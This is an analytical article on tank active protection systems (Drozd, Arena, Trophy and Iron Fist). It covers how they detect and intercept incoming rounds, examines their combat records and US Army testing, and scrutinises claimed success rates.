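# Tank active protection systems: Drozd, Arena, Trophy and Iron Fist as defenses that fire without human approval

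## Drozd and Arena: how the first active protection systems worked

An active protection system (APS) is mounted on a vehicle to detect incoming anti-tank weapons and stop them before impact. It consists of a sensor (usually a radar), a computer and launchers. Once the crew switches it on, it fires by itself, because a rocket launched from nearby can arrive in a fraction of a second. The Soviet Union fielded the first APS, Drozd (Russian for "thrush"), in the early 1980s. Russia followed with Arena in the 1990s, and Israel later with Trophy and Iron Fist. The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. On a plain reading, a switched-on APS fits that definition, so its record matters to the dispute over such weapons.

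### Why armor stopped being enough

Most of the weapons that an APS has to stop carry a shaped charge, which is explosive packed behind a hollow metal cone, usually of copper. The detonation collapses the cone into a thin jet that moves at several kilometers per second and, in the best modern warheads, penetrates nearly a meter of steel. Almost all of the jet's energy comes from the explosive, not the speed of the round, so a rocket that one soldier can carry may pierce armor that once required a heavy gun. But if the warhead detonates several meters too early, the jet stretches, breaks up and scatters before it reaches the tank.

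Armies traditionally protected tanks by adding armor, but the weight became a problem. An American officer named Vanyo said in the U.S. Army's *Army developing improved active protection systems for vehicle armor* (2017) that the Abrams tank had become so heavy that it was difficult to move and many bridges could not bear it. Extra weight also increases fuel use and wears out the suspension, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Army and Marine Corps Active Protection System (APS) Efforts* (2016). From the 1980s armies added reactive armor, explosive tiles that detonate when a round strikes them and disrupt the warhead's armor-piercing jet. Weapon designers responded with tandem warheads, in which a first charge sets off the tile and a second attacks the armor behind it.

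The two kinds of weapon that carry these warheads pose different problems. A rocket-propelled grenade (RPG) is an unguided, shoulder-fired rocket that is cheap, easy to use, and usually fired from within a few hundred meters. From a hundred meters away, it arrives in under a second. An anti-tank guided missile can come from several kilometers away and is guided all the way to its target. The Soviet-designed Konkurs, for example, has a range of 4 kilometers and takes about twenty seconds to fly that far.

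Which defenses can work depends on whether the incoming weapon is guided. Soft-kill systems use smoke or jammers to hide the vehicle or disrupt the weapon's guidance. Russia's Shtora-1, for example, shines an infrared lamp at the launcher's tracker, which then confuses the lamp with the flare on the missile's tail. US Army officials told the Congressional Research Service that most guided missiles then in use were highly susceptible to soft kill. But each jammer has to match a particular kind of guidance. An RPG has no guidance to disrupt, and smoke does little once the gunner has fired. That leaves hard-kill systems, such as Drozd and Arena, which physically strike or blast the incoming weapon.

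### One engagement, step by step

Drozd's sensors were two small forward-facing Doppler radars, one on each side of the turret. A radar wave that bounces off an approaching object returns at a slightly higher frequency, and a Doppler radar uses the size of this shift to measure the closing speed. The shift equals twice the speed times the radar's frequency, divided by the speed of light. Drozd transmitted at 24.5 gigahertz, so an object closing at 70 meters per second shifted the echo by about 11 kilohertz, and one closing at 700 meters per second shifted it by about 114 kilohertz.

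Those two speeds are the limits of Drozd's filter. Defense Update's *DROZD Hard-Kill Active Defense System* lists 70 to 700 meters per second as the range within which the system could engage a missile or grenade. The lower limit, about 250 kilometers per hour, excludes birds, thrown stones, falling debris and other vehicles. The upper limit excludes most rifle fire at close range, since a bullet typically leaves the barrel at 700 to 900 meters per second. It also excludes the metal darts that tank guns fire at 1,500 meters per second or more, so Drozd gave no protection against them. Speed alone cannot exclude every bullet, because bullets slow down in flight to speeds within the range. Presumably the system rejected these because their radar echoes were weak, but published descriptions of Drozd do not discuss this.

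Before treating an object inside the speed band as a target, the computer had to work out from successive echoes whether it would hit the tank. Active protection systems generally do this by calculating whether the object's path passes through an imaginary zone around the vehicle. If a rocket is going to miss, the system does not fire.

If the incoming round's path led into the zone, the computer launched one of eight 107 mm rockets, four on each side of the turret, each weighing 19 kilograms. A time-delay fuze set off the rocket's warhead when the round was about 7 meters from the tank, and the burst sprayed 3-gram metal slugs. A round traveling at 300 meters per second covers that distance in 23 thousandths of a second. The slugs could break up the round's body, wreck its fuze, or set off its shaped charge too early, so that the jet had several meters of air in which to fall apart.

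Engineers set the speed band, the zone and the detonation distance in advance, and the system does not learn or adapt. The crew only turned it on and pointed the turret. Any object with the right speed and path triggers a shot, which makes the system predictable enough for an enemy to exploit. The Russian RPG-30 fires a decoy rocket from a second, thinner tube a fraction of a second before the real one. The decoy meets the criteria, so the defending system should use its shot on it.

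### Drozd in service

German engineers tested an active protection system before Drozd, in 1969, according to the armor blog Below the Turret Ring's *Hardkill APS overview* (2017), and American designers had worked on the concept since the early 1950s without getting a system onto a vehicle in service. The KBP design bureau developed Drozd between 1977 and 1982, and its chief designer, Vasily Bakalov, received the Lenin Prize for the work.

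The Soviet army dropped the project. The naval infantry, the Soviet marines, took it over because the T-72 was too big and heavy for many landing craft and they needed to keep the old T-55 in service. A plant in Lviv rebuilt about 250 T-55s with Drozd, and the rebuilt tank was designated the T-55AD. Some accounts date the conversions to 1981 and 1982, while Defense Update puts the first installation in 1983. The usual cost figures are $170 million for development and $30,000 for each set, but they are reliable only to an order of magnitude because dollar prices for a secret Soviet program depend on the choice of exchange rate.

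Drozd's main limitation was its coverage. It protected an arc of about 60 degrees in front of the turret, according to the Congressional Research Service. Defense Update gives 40 degrees for each of the two groups of radar and rockets, but labels that figure an assumption. To cover another direction, the crew had to know where the next shot would come from and turn the turret toward it, which took the gun off its target. Vertically, the arc ran from 6 degrees below the horizontal to 20 above, so a man with an RPG on the roof of a five-story building would have been above it at any distance under about forty meters.

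The Soviet forces came to prefer reactive armor for their old T-55s because it was simpler and Drozd's fragments had proved dangerous to soldiers on foot. KBP later offered Drozd-2, which used more launch tubes to widen the arc to 120 degrees, but it was never widely adopted. Russia lost one prototype tank equipped with Drozd-2 in Ukraine in March 2022.

### Did Drozd stop 80% of RPGs in Afghanistan?

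Almost every account of this history includes the claim that Drozd was 80% successful against RPGs in Afghanistan, where Soviet troops fought from 1979 to 1989. If true, this would be the earliest combat result for any active protection system. The Congressional Research Service gave Congress the figure in one sentence, without the number of shots, the date or the unit.

The Congressional Research Service's passage on Drozd cites a single page of a 1998 article by Tom Meyer in *ARMOR*, the magazine of the US Army's tank branch. Meyer was an American captain writing nine years after the Soviet withdrawal, so he must have gotten the number from someone else, and the congressional researchers did not trace it further. Sources that appear to support the number independently may well all rely on the same one.

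Some writers who rely on the same page of Meyer's article instead describe the 80% as an increase in the survival rate, which is different from stopping 80% of the grenades. An 80% increase could raise the survival rate of tanks under attack from 50% to 90%, or from 20% to 36%, so the figure is of little use without knowing the survival rate without Drozd.

Sources disagree on whether Drozd went to Afghanistan. Shephard Media's *Decisive Edge* states that T-55AD tanks deployed there. Defense Update's *Active Protection Systems for AFVs* connects Drozd's development with the Afghan war but reports no combat results. Below the Turret Ring calls its use there "unconfirmed rumors." According to other accounts, the Soviet military kept the converted tanks in storage to protect the secret, which is hard to reconcile with exposing them to ambush and capture. The tanks also belonged to marines equipped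 for landings from the sea, who were not the obvious force to send to a landlocked country.

A small trial in Afghanistan is still possible. The Soviet army used T-55 and T-62 tanks there, and a few T-62s also received Drozd. But if attackers had fired evenly from all sides, a system with a 60-degree arc could have engaged only about one grenade in six. An 80% success rate would have to refer to grenades fired from the front, or to a test arranged that way.

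The Soviet Union built a few hundred Drozd sets during the Afghan war and put nearly all of them on its marines' tanks. The source of the 80% figure has not been traced, so the figure is not evidence that automatic interception works in combat.

### Arena

On December 31, 1994, Russian armored columns drove into Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, and Chechen fighters destroyed them in the streets with RPGs. The following February, Defense Minister Pavel Grachev publicly admitted weaknesses in the T-80 tank. Arena, from the KBM design bureau in Kolomna, had been in development since at least 1993 and reportedly intercepted a guided missile at the Kubinka proving ground in early 1995, within weeks of the battle. Grozny strengthened the designers' case for a system already under development, although Arena is often presented as a response to the battle, including in *Learning From Their Mistakes*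 by Geibel (1997), an American tank platoon leader.

Like Drozd, Arena engages threats moving at 70 to 700 meters per second, but it differs in nearly every other way. It has a single large radar on a mast at the back of the turret roof. Instead of Drozd's eight rockets in two clusters, it carries 22 to 26 flat charges in armored slots around the turret. Their fields of fire overlap, so using one does not leave a gap in the defense. The radar detects a threat about 50 meters away. The computer then selects and launches a charge, and the radar tracks the threat until a command detonates the charge. StrategyPage's *Armor* (2002) relays the maker's claim that this destroys the threat three to six meters from the vehicle.

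The coverage is wider, but sources disagree on how much. Geibel gives an arc of 110 degrees, StrategyPage 270, and Defense Update 360. Reference works list 260 to 300 degrees depending on the vehicle, with a gap at the rear of the turret, and this range seems the best supported.

Arena was also meant to stop missiles that fly over a tank and fire down through the thin roof. The Russian catalog entry *Arena-E Active Protection System* describes the export version as protecting against weapons that attack by "direct hit or near miss," while Geibel lists near misses among the false targets that the system disregards. Both can be right only if the computer's zone extends somewhat above the roof, so that a missile passing just overhead counts as a threat and one passing well to the side does not.

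The most quoted timing for Arena is Geibel's figure of 0.07 seconds from detecting a threat to destroying it. This can only apply to the fastest threats. A round at the top of the speed band travels 49 meters in that time, almost the entire detection distance. A grenade at 200 meters per second takes more than 0.2 seconds after detection to come within six meters of the tank, and Arena cannot destroy it before then. A figure of 0.05 seconds is also cited as the computer's reaction time, but it appears to leave out the flight of the charge.

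After each shot, the system needs 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to reset. If two grenades flew at 200 meters per second less than 40 meters apart, the second would arrive before even the fastest reset, so two gunners with good timing could in principle get it through. The RPG-30's decoy exploits the same delay.

In Geibel's description, the tank commander switches Arena on before entering a hostile area, watches a display of the remaining charges, and can manually override the system and fire it. This is human supervision, in which the machine attacks without approval but a person can switch it off or override it. The manual control lets the commander fire the system but not veto a particular shot, because there would be no time to do so.

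It is unclear how much of this anyone outside the maker's circle has checked. Geibel lists one reference, a 1996 article in *Military Parade*, a magazine devoted to the Russian arms industry. StrategyPage reported a press statement by the head of the design bureau, and the catalog is meant to sell weapons. The sources agree on many points largely because they share an origin.

Some of the claims are also more modest than they sound. Arena was supposed to double a tank's chance of surviving an assault, but the accompanying promise was to cut losses by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7, or 33 to 41% fewer tanks lost. Geibel repeats the assurance that tanks with Arena would not interfere with one another electronically. But the US Congressional Budget Office, in a 2012 study quoted by the Congressional Research Service, still listed interference between neighboring systems as an unsolved problem, along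 with how to decide which vehicle should fire when several detect the same round.

Arena was slow to find buyers. In May 2002, seven years after the Kubinka test, the head of KBM announced that development of Arena-E was nearly complete. Arena had still not entered mass production by 2011, and Russian tanks went into Ukraine without it in 2022.

### Arena-M in Ukraine

Arena-M is the version that finally reached the troops. Petrov (2025), in *IDEX 2025*, reported from an arms fair in Abu Dhabi that KBM said it had integrated the system on the Russian army's T-90M. The model on show had 12 interceptors, six on each side, and small pyrotechnic motors turn each one toward the threat after launch. The commander can switch the system on or off, but it otherwise needs no human in the loop. KBM was confident that the system could defeat top-attack missiles and drones. The company's representative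 said the system had no rear-facing radar.

Arena's original filter would have screened out first-person-view (FPV) drones along with birds. These cheap explosive quadcopters, which both sides fly into vehicles by video link, typically travel at 30 to 40 meters per second, about half the old lower limit. The engineers had to adapt the system to slower objects, which also lets more birds and other unwanted objects through the filter. KBM has not published the new threshold.

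In July 2026 the Russian army in Ukraine received its first T-72B3A tanks, which have Arena-M as standard, and sent them into combat near Maiak in the Donetsk region on July 23. Footage that appeared the next day showed drones hitting the back of one tank with no response from the system, and commentators called Arena-M a failure. A later analysis held that the system had already intercepted about a dozen drones and run out of charges. That claim calls for caution because the tank carries only 12 interceptors, so nearly every one would have had to stop a drone. An empty launcher would show only that the system had fired 12 times, not how many drones it had stopped. The missing rear radar could also explain some of the hits on the back of the tank.

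The best independent evidence so far is a visual analysis for the defense publisher Janes, *Russian tank observed for first time likely using Arena-M APS against UAV* (Vranic and Barton, 2026). It examines a video that Ukraine's border guard service posted in late July. One tank, number 133, appears to fire an interceptor at an approaching quadcopter and destroy it. Vranic and Barton inferred this from the upward direction of the blast and from burning debris behind the tank, which kept driving. Other drones then appear to have destroyed number 133. Drones also seem to have destroyed a second tank in the video, and the fate of a third is unclear. The video cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because Ukrainian drone units chose what to publish and had little reason to show tanks that got away. It also shows only drone attacks, so it does not test whether Arena can stop RPGs and guided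 missiles in combat, as KBM had claimed in selling it since the 1990s.

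## Trophy: the 2011 interception near Gaza, later combat and the US Abrams

The Israeli company Rafael developed Trophy with the radar maker Elta. Israeli tanks had been using it in combat for fifteen years by the time Arena-M reached the front in Ukraine, and no other active protection system has a comparable combat record. But nearly all the evidence on how well it works comes from the Israeli army, Rafael, or American tests whose detailed results are secret.

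### How Trophy works

Trophy's radar has four flat antennas around the turret, so it covers all directions, while Drozd covered only an arc at the front. Like other active protection systems, Trophy ignores rounds that will miss. When a round is heading for the vehicle, the system alerts the crew, tracks the round and fires once it is close enough, according to Defense Update's *Merkava 4 Equipped with Trophy Defeats an RPG* (2011).

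Trophy has two launchers that rotate to face the threat, whereas Drozd's rockets and the original Arena's charges pointed in fixed directions. Each launcher fires a plate of explosively formed projectiles, and a mechanical arm loads another, according to Lappin in *Rafael announces Trophy APS upgrade to counter higher threats*. Each projectile starts as a shallow metal dish, which the explosive behind it folds into a compact slug. Unlike a shaped charge's jet, the slug stays in one piece over a long distance. Trophy fires a burst of these small slugs at the incoming warhead to break it up or set it off early.

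Nick Brown, an editor at Jane's, said in Reuters' *ISRAEL/UK/FILE* (2011) that the burst destroys the round 10 to 30 meters from the vehicle. At that distance, a grenade flying at 200 meters per second is 0.05 to 0.15 seconds from impact. Trophy destroys rounds farther out than Drozd or Arena did, which gives the shaped-charge jet more room to break up. Reuters also reported that the radar could track six targets at once and that each launcher could fire six times before reloading. Like Drozd, Trophy cannot stop the metal darts that tank guns fire, but Rafael says it can stop shaped-charge shells from the same guns and poses minimal risk to people nearby.

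Trophy's radar also traces the round's path backward to estimate where the shot came from, and the system shows the crew that location. The makers of Drozd and Arena did not advertise this feature. Trophy intercepts the round automatically, but the crew decides whether to return fire.

### Why Israel adopted it

In July 2006 Israel went to war in Lebanon against Hezbollah, an armed group with large stocks of Russian-designed guided missiles. According to the Congressional Research Service, missiles reportedly hit about 50 Merkavas, Israel's main battle tank, and penetrated about 20 of them, causing 23 crew casualties. Defense Update reported more than 40 tanks hit, and Reuters reported that Hezbollah destroyed or disabled some three dozen, more than a tenth of the force deployed. These figures may not conflict, since a hit can disable a tank without piercing its armor.

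Hezbollah's crews fired repeatedly from positions that the Israelis struggled to find, which is why a radar that locates the shooter is useful. Israel sped up its work on active protection after the war and began installing Trophy on the Merkava Mk 4 in late 2010. In January 2011 it deployed the first of these tanks along the Gaza border, where a Kornet guided missile had recently hit a Merkava.

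In 2006, missiles hit 50 tanks that did not have Trophy and failed to penetrate about 30 of them. So when a tank with Trophy survives an attack in a later war, its armor rather than Trophy may have saved it.

### March 1, 2011

The first interception came within weeks. A Merkava from Battalion 9 of the 401st Armored Brigade was on routine patrol near the border fence in the southern Gaza Strip when someone fired an anti-tank weapon at it. Trophy destroyed the projectile in flight, and nobody in the tank was hurt. The brigade's soldiers had first trained with the system three months earlier.

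In the Israeli army's account, carried by DefenceTalk, an officer involved in the investigation said the soldiers "were not even sure" that anyone had fired at them. StrategyPage also reported that the crew learned of the interception only afterward. These reports are hard to reconcile with Defense Update's description of a system that warns the crew and then fires. The warning and the explosion may have come within about a second of each other, making them hard to tell apart. Nobody in the tank approved the shot, and the crew may not have known about the threat before the system fired.

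Soldiers then spotted people in the area the shot had come from, fired at them and reported a hit. The Israeli account does not mention whether the radar had directed the soldiers there.

The weapon was probably an RPG. Most accounts, including those of Reuters, Defense Update and StrategyPage, identify it as one. The exception is Defense Media Network's *Are Active Protection Systems Coming of Age?*, which names a Kornet, a much heavier guided missile. The Israeli army used the phrase "anti-tank missile," but this is weak evidence because people often use "missile" for both kinds of weapon, as Brown did in the Reuters report, which itself identified the weapon as a grenade. The Kornet version may come from a second interception later that month, which StrategyPage said possibly involved a Kornet, or from the Kornet hit that preceded Trophy's deployment.

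Palestinian fighters claimed that they had hit the tank. According to Defense Update, some reports placed the interception close enough to set off the tank's automatic fire-suppression system, which could have looked like a hit from a distance.

Defense Media Network and Defense Update both called the 2011 interception the first in combat by any active protection system. If they were right, Drozd cannot have stopped 80% of RPGs in Afghanistan. The 2011 interception is also much better documented than the Drozd claim, with a date, a place, a named unit and an army statement within a day. But it was only one shot, and the Israeli army was the main source for what happened.

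### Gaza in 2014 and the wars since 2023

The brigade's commander, Colonel Enav Shalev, said after the interception that his forces could now take greater calculated risks on missions. If commanders send tanks with Trophy into more dangerous places, later losses will understate how much the system helps.

Israel's next large test of Trophy was the war in Gaza in July and August 2014. The Congressional Research Service quotes a report that no Israeli tank was confirmed destroyed, and that Israel lost none of its Namers, heavy troop carriers built on the Merkava's hull. An RPG killed seven soldiers in an M113, a much older carrier with thinner armor. The contrast with 2006 impressed American officials, but Trophy was only part of the reason for it. The same report also credits the armor of the Merkava and the Namer and, more tentatively, Israeli tactics that directed heavy fire at missile teams.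 Israel was also fighting Hamas this time, rather than Hezbollah as in 2006. Without a count of the rounds that would have hit and the share that Trophy stopped, the absence of confirmed tank losses cannot show how much the system contributed.

The Israeli military estimated that Trophy intercepted thousands of Kornet missiles and RPGs after October 2023, at a rate of about 85% (Greenberg, 2026, *New Trophy deal expands defensive suite's Leopard 2 A8 tank user base*). This is the best available figure for the period, but it covers the whole of what Israel calls the Iron Swords war and does not separate Gaza from Lebanon or missiles from grenades.

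"Thousands" implies at least 2,000 interceptions, and at an 85% success rate, about 350 more rounds would have gotten past the system. If the army counted only the rounds that Trophy fired at, rather than every round that was going to hit a tank, the 85% leaves out those that the radar never detected, and the real protection was lower. It is also unclear how crews in combat could have counted thousands of attacks accurately, given that the first crew was unsure there had been one. It seems well established that Trophy has intercepted a large number of rounds, but the 85% is an estimate by an army that relies on the system to protect its soldiers, and no outsider has checked it.

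### Drones and attacks from above

Rafael designed Trophy to stop weapons that fly at a tank from the side. Small drones can instead drop a warhead on the tank's thin roof or dive into it. Some guided missiles also dive onto the roof. Hezbollah has used one of these, the Iranian Almas, which is a copy of Rafael's Spike missile and climbs before diving onto its target.

During the first year of the Gaza war, some Israeli battalions fitted metal cages over their Merkavas' turrets. Rafael then announced that it had upgraded Trophy's detection and interception to deal with drones and top-attack missiles. Company sources declined to tell Lappin how. The upgraded system would have to detect objects higher above the tank and aim its launchers at them. It would probably also have to recognize slower objects, with the same risk of false alarms that Arena's designers faced. Rafael has not published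 test results showing how well it does this.

The threat grew when fighting in Lebanon resumed in March 2026 and Hezbollah began using first-person-view drones that trail a fiber-optic cable back to the operator. Jamming does not work on them because the operator steers through the cable instead of by radio (Stracquadanio, 2026, *Frustrating Israel, fiber-optic killer drone technology has arrived in southern Lebanon*). A military expert close to Hezbollah put the cost at $300 to $400 each. StrategyPage's 2011 price for one Trophy system, about $300,000, would buy at least 750 of them. Hezbollah released its first video of such a drone attacking an Israeli tank in late March. By mid-August it had claimed more than 70 explosive-drone attacks on Israeli forces of all kinds, and Israel had tested over 100 countermeasures (Crissy, 2026, *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV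 drones still threaten troops*).

On June 19, 2026, an attack in southern Lebanon killed all four men in a tank of the 401st Brigade, including the commander of its 52nd Battalion. An initial army investigation found that a drone with an anti-tank warhead, not a guided missile, had struck the tank (Ganot, 2026, *IDF probe finds Hezbollah drone armed with anti-tank explosive killed 4-man tank*). Israel National News' *IDF* (2026) reports that Hezbollah first fired anti-tank weapons, and that the drone then entered through the corridor at the rear of the tank and exploded inside. The 401st made the first Trophy interception, so this tank may well have had the system. But neither report mentions Trophy, and it is unknown whether it was working or fired. The attack shows that drones can kill the crew of a modern Israeli tank, but it does not establish that Trophy tried to stop this one and failed.

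In June 2026 Rafael unveiled a drone interceptor, separate from Trophy and made with the Israeli company SpearUAV, that a moving armored vehicle can launch, according to Walla's *רפאל חושפת פתרון להגנת סוללות כיפת ברזל מתקיפות רחפנים* (2026).

### How the US Army came to buy Trophy

The US Army could have chosen Trophy a decade before it did. In March 2006, the army instead awarded the American company Raytheon a contract worth up to $70 million to develop an active protection system for the Future Combat Systems, a planned family of new vehicles. That September, a press report alleged that the army had turned down a working Israeli system because of "money and politics" and that American troops were dying as a result.

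Defense Media Network reports that a Pentagon office tested seven systems in 2006 and judged Trophy the most effective, with 30 hits out of 30. The army objected that Trophy could fire only a single shot, would cause more collateral damage than Raytheon's design and might give soldiers a false sense of security. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found no conflict of interest and concluded that Raytheon had won on technical merit, even though its technology was less mature.

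The army's choice of Raytheon's system, Quick Kill, turned out badly. Quick Kill launches interceptors upward from the vehicle's roof and steers them to the threat. The army canceled the Future Combat Systems program in 2009, gave Raytheon another contract for a different vehicle in 2012 and cut off that funding in 2014. By 2016, after ten years of work by Raytheon, Quick Kill was still not in service. Trophy, meanwhile, could reload itself by 2011, which answered the complaint about its single shot.

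A law for the 2008 fiscal year required the Pentagon to test American and foreign systems with live weapons. The army concluded that none was ready for use, that the tests had not supported the manufacturers' claims, and that it had no plan of its own for using such systems in battle. The law mainly covered light wheeled vehicles, which have much less armor than a tank against debris from an interception, so the army's conclusions apply less to the Abrams. Trophy also went through a six-week American evaluation on a Stryker, a wheeled troop carrier, and Defense Update reported in 2011 that it had withstood numerous missile and rocket attacks. But in 2013, American, British and Canadian evaluators again judged the available systems too risky.

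In October 2016 the army nevertheless ordered an existing system for the Abrams. Its officials told the Congressional Research Service that the risks were the same as in 2013 but that the threats had changed, and Russia's 2014 invasion of Ukraine had made a land war in Europe seem possible again. Israel's experience in Gaza had probably also made officials less skeptical.

### The Abrams tests

The most independent evidence on Trophy comes from the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees weapons tests and reports on them to Congress. The army completed the first phase of testing on the Abrams in September 2017, with up to 50 live-fire events. About 70% measured basic performance, and the rest took place in more realistic surroundings. Trophy countered most of the threats in simple conditions.

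The first phase had several weaknesses. For most shots, the army used a bare hull and turret that did not power the system as a working tank would. It also relied heavily on the contractors to set Trophy up. Because it used plain steel plates in place of the Abrams's complex armor, it could not determine how much damage debris from a successful interception would do to a real tank.

In fiscal year 2022 the army fired at a fully working Abrams in 39 live-fire tests. Some tests added background clutter, concrete walls, gunfire, nearby vehicles or a turning turret, which could confuse the radar or obstruct the launcher. DOT&E's *Active Protection System (APS) for Abrams and Bradley* concludes that Trophy intercepts "most of the incoming threats in basic range conditions and engagements," and that the tank's own armor adequately protects the crew from the debris. This public conclusion does not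 cover the harder conditions. The following year's report, DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Packages (SEPs) and Active Protection System (APS)*, states that Trophy works "with exceptions for certain range conditions and engagement profiles." DOT&E did not publicly specify the exceptions.

The exact rates are in two classified reports, from June 2020 and March 2023. "Most" could mean 60% or 95%. Even a perfect score in 39 tests would be consistent with a true failure rate as high as about 7%, assuming the tests were all alike. The results are compatible with Israel's 85% but do not confirm it. They weaken the 30 out of 30 from 2006, at least as a guide to how well Trophy performs against a wider range of attacks.

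In 2021, DOT&E's *Abrams M1A2 System Enhancement Package version 3 (SEPv3) Tank with Trophy* reported that the army had never written operational requirements for Trophy, which made it harder to plan the tests and judge the results. The army authorized Trophy's urgent release to units in May 2023 without any published minimum success rate.

### Weight and installation

Trophy made the Abrams much heavier, although active protection systems are supposed to spare tanks the weight of more armor. DOT&E reported an added weight of 7,200 pounds (3.3 metric tons) in 2018 and about 5,000 pounds (2.3 metric tons) in later years, with no public explanation for the difference. Defense Media Network lists the standard Trophy system at almost 1,800 pounds, so most of the added weight presumably comes from mountings and other changes to a tank that was not designed for Trophy. The Merkava Mk 4, by contrast,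 was designed with Trophy in mind. The extra weight made the Abrams harder to transport, and the army had to plan an upgrade to the vehicle that tows broken-down tanks.

In 2018 the US Army planned to equip four armored brigades with Trophy by the end of fiscal year 2020. It sent tanks with the system to Europe and stored kits for crews to install when needed. By October 2023 the tanks had been operating in Europe for three years. Major General Glenn Dean, who ran the army's ground combat programs, told Defense News that month that the army was "very happy" with the performance but that installation was "a little bit of a burden."

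### Orders and plans in 2026

European armies are buying Trophy for the Leopard 2, a German tank that many of them use. In January 2026 Rafael announced a €300 million deal to equip the Leopard 2A8s of Lithuania, the Netherlands, the Czech Republic and Croatia. Germany has ordered it for its Leopards, and it will be standard on future versions, according to Shephard's *Active protection systems*, an article sponsored by Rafael. The orders show that these armies trust the system, but none has published its own interception rates.

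In November 2026, a German brigade stationed in Lithuania showed its troops cutting steel mesh with grinders and bolting it above the turret of a Leopard 2A7A1 that already had Trophy. The cage is meant to stop small drones from diving onto the roof, a threat Trophy was not designed for, according to Militarnyi's *Improvised Cage Armor Installed on a German Leopard 2 Tank* (2026). It is unclear whether this tank had Rafael's upgrade.

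In September 2023 the US Army canceled its next Abrams upgrade in favor of a new version, the M1E3. The new tank is meant to have active protection built in rather than bolted on as another kit, though the system may not be Trophy. The first early prototype appeared in January 2026. Four more are due to reach a brigade of the 1st Cavalry Division in Texas by the end of the year, according to InternetUA's *Армія США показала танк майбутнього M1E3 Abrams у дії* (2026). Dean said in 2023 that the army also wanted to protect the tops of its vehicles against drones, but that the details were classified.

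## Iron Fist and the danger to soldiers on foot

Unlike a tank, whose crew can fight for hours with the hatches shut, an infantry fighting vehicle such as the American Bradley has to stop and let soldiers out, often within range of the enemy. Its active protection system may fire while those soldiers are standing next to it. The designers of Iron Fist, the Israeli system that the US Army chose for the Bradley, tried to reduce the danger to them by attacking the incoming weapon with blast instead of metal fragments.

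### How Iron Fist works

Israel Military Industries (IMI), which the Israeli company Elbit later took over, revealed Iron Fist in 2006. The system combines electronically steered radar panels with infrared sensors to cover all directions, according to Δημητράτος (2026), in *Bradley*. A computer calculates the threat's path and the best point to intercept it within milliseconds. The system then launches a projectile, shaped like a mortar round, that explodes near the threat. The blast wave breaks up the threat or knocks it off course. The projectile's casing is combustible, so it leaves few fragments.

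Blast weakens quickly with distance. A kilogram of TNT exploding in open air (a round number, not Iron Fist's actual charge) produces a peak pressure of about 200 kilopascals at two meters, 30 at five and 10 at ten. Eardrums begin to rupture at around 35 kilopascals, and lung damage requires several times that pressure. A soldier ten meters away would probably escape injury from the blast itself, but a metal fragment can kill at many times that distance.

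But relying on blast also makes interception harder. A spray of fragments can hit a round several meters away, while a blast has to go off almost next to it. A missile flying at 200 meters per second covers a meter in 5 thousandths of a second, so a small timing error can make the interceptor fail.

A round knocked 10 degrees off course when it is ten meters away will miss its aim point by about 1.8 meters, which may not be enough to clear the vehicle. The deflection may still help, because a shaped charge that arrives at the wrong angle does less damage. Israeli press reported in 2011 that Iron Fist had intercepted the metal darts that tank guns fire, which neither Drozd nor Trophy can stop, in a trial in the United States. A dart is long and thin, and it penetrates much less armor if it is tilted when it strikes.

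### Light vehicles and thin armor

Iron Fist added 1,543 pounds (700 kilograms) to the Bradley in the 2018 tests, according to DOT&E, and about 1,780 pounds (810 kilograms) after a redesign. Trophy added about 5,000 pounds to the Abrams. The Israeli news site NEWSru says in *Армия США начала получать БТР с израильскими "Иглами дикобраза"* (2026) that the United States chose Iron Fist for lighter vehicles because it weighs less and is smaller.

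Even this lighter system needed more electrical power than the Bradley A3, the version then in service, could generate, so the testers borrowed components from the A4, which was still in development. The army expected to leave most of its Bradleys unchanged, according to The War Zone's *Thousands Of Army Bradleys Don’t Have The Power*.

Vehicles with thin armor also need a more effective interception. Even when the system hits the incoming round, pieces of the round and what remains of the warhead's jet may still reach the vehicle. The Abrams has enough armor to absorb them, but the Bradley has less, and DOT&E concluded that it would need a more efficient interception than Trophy provides to keep them from penetrating the hull.

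The army had already seen this problem on the Stryker in tests that ended in March 2018, when the vehicle's basic armor regularly suffered damage even though an American system called Iron Curtain had intercepted the threat. DOT&E judged that the Stryker would need better armor to use Iron Curtain, and the army looked for another system. Iron Fist therefore has to leave less of the threat intact than Trophy does, using a method with less room for error.

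### The American tests

The army finished the first phase of Iron Fist testing in August 2018, after up to 50 live-fire events at a range in Alabama. In a preliminary assessment, it concluded that the system intercepted threats inconsistently. Two leading causes were interceptors that failed to explode and power failures in the launcher. A dud interceptor fails to protect the vehicle and, if it has left the launcher, also puts an unexploded munition on the ground where soldiers may soon walk.

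The army nevertheless announced in December 2018 that it had chosen Iron Fist for the Bradley. It had reasons to continue, because the alternatives for light vehicles were poor and the manufacturer had proposed fixes for the faults. DOT&E later wrote that poor performance had led to a significant redesign before the second phase.

That phase ran from February to September 2022. The testers fired live and inert weapons at Bradleys in realistic conditions, including rain, mud and urban clutter. Dunn (2023), in *Army announces improved test results in lightweight active protection systems*, reported that the army considered the results significantly better than before. DOT&E agreed that Iron Fist had improved at detecting, tracking and intercepting threats "in basic range conditions," but said it still had deficiencies in effectiveness and left the details to a classified report.

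DOT&E also could not judge the system that soldiers would receive. In 2018 it had recommended that the army minimize the contractor's involvement in the second phase. In 2022 the contractor made so many software and calibration changes during testing that DOT&E declined to assess the system's effectiveness or the vehicle's survivability. A 70% interception rate circulates for the redesigned Iron Fist. If that figure comes from these tests, it probably combines results from several versions of the software and may not describe any one of them.

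The army planned to repeat the tests with production versions before a trial with soldiers in fiscal year 2025. DOT&E planned reports that year on the system's effectiveness and the Bradley's survivability. But DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) has no article on Iron Fist and does not list either report as completed, although the Bradley's active protection system was still on DOT&E's oversight list in September 2025. The annual report does not show whether the army ran the repeat tests late or fixed the deficiencies before delivering the system to troops.

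### The first deliveries

The U.S. Army unveiled the M2A4E1, the Bradley version that carries Iron Fist, in 2024. On October 7, 2026, Δημητράτος reported that the 1st Cavalry Division in Texas had received its first M2A4E1s, along with M7A4E1s, a related version for soldiers who direct artillery and air strikes. The source was the division's official social media post, which does not describe how well the system works. An earlier army article, *Ironhorse “Charges” Forward with Transforming in Contact*, said that one of the division's brigades would receive the newest Bradleys.

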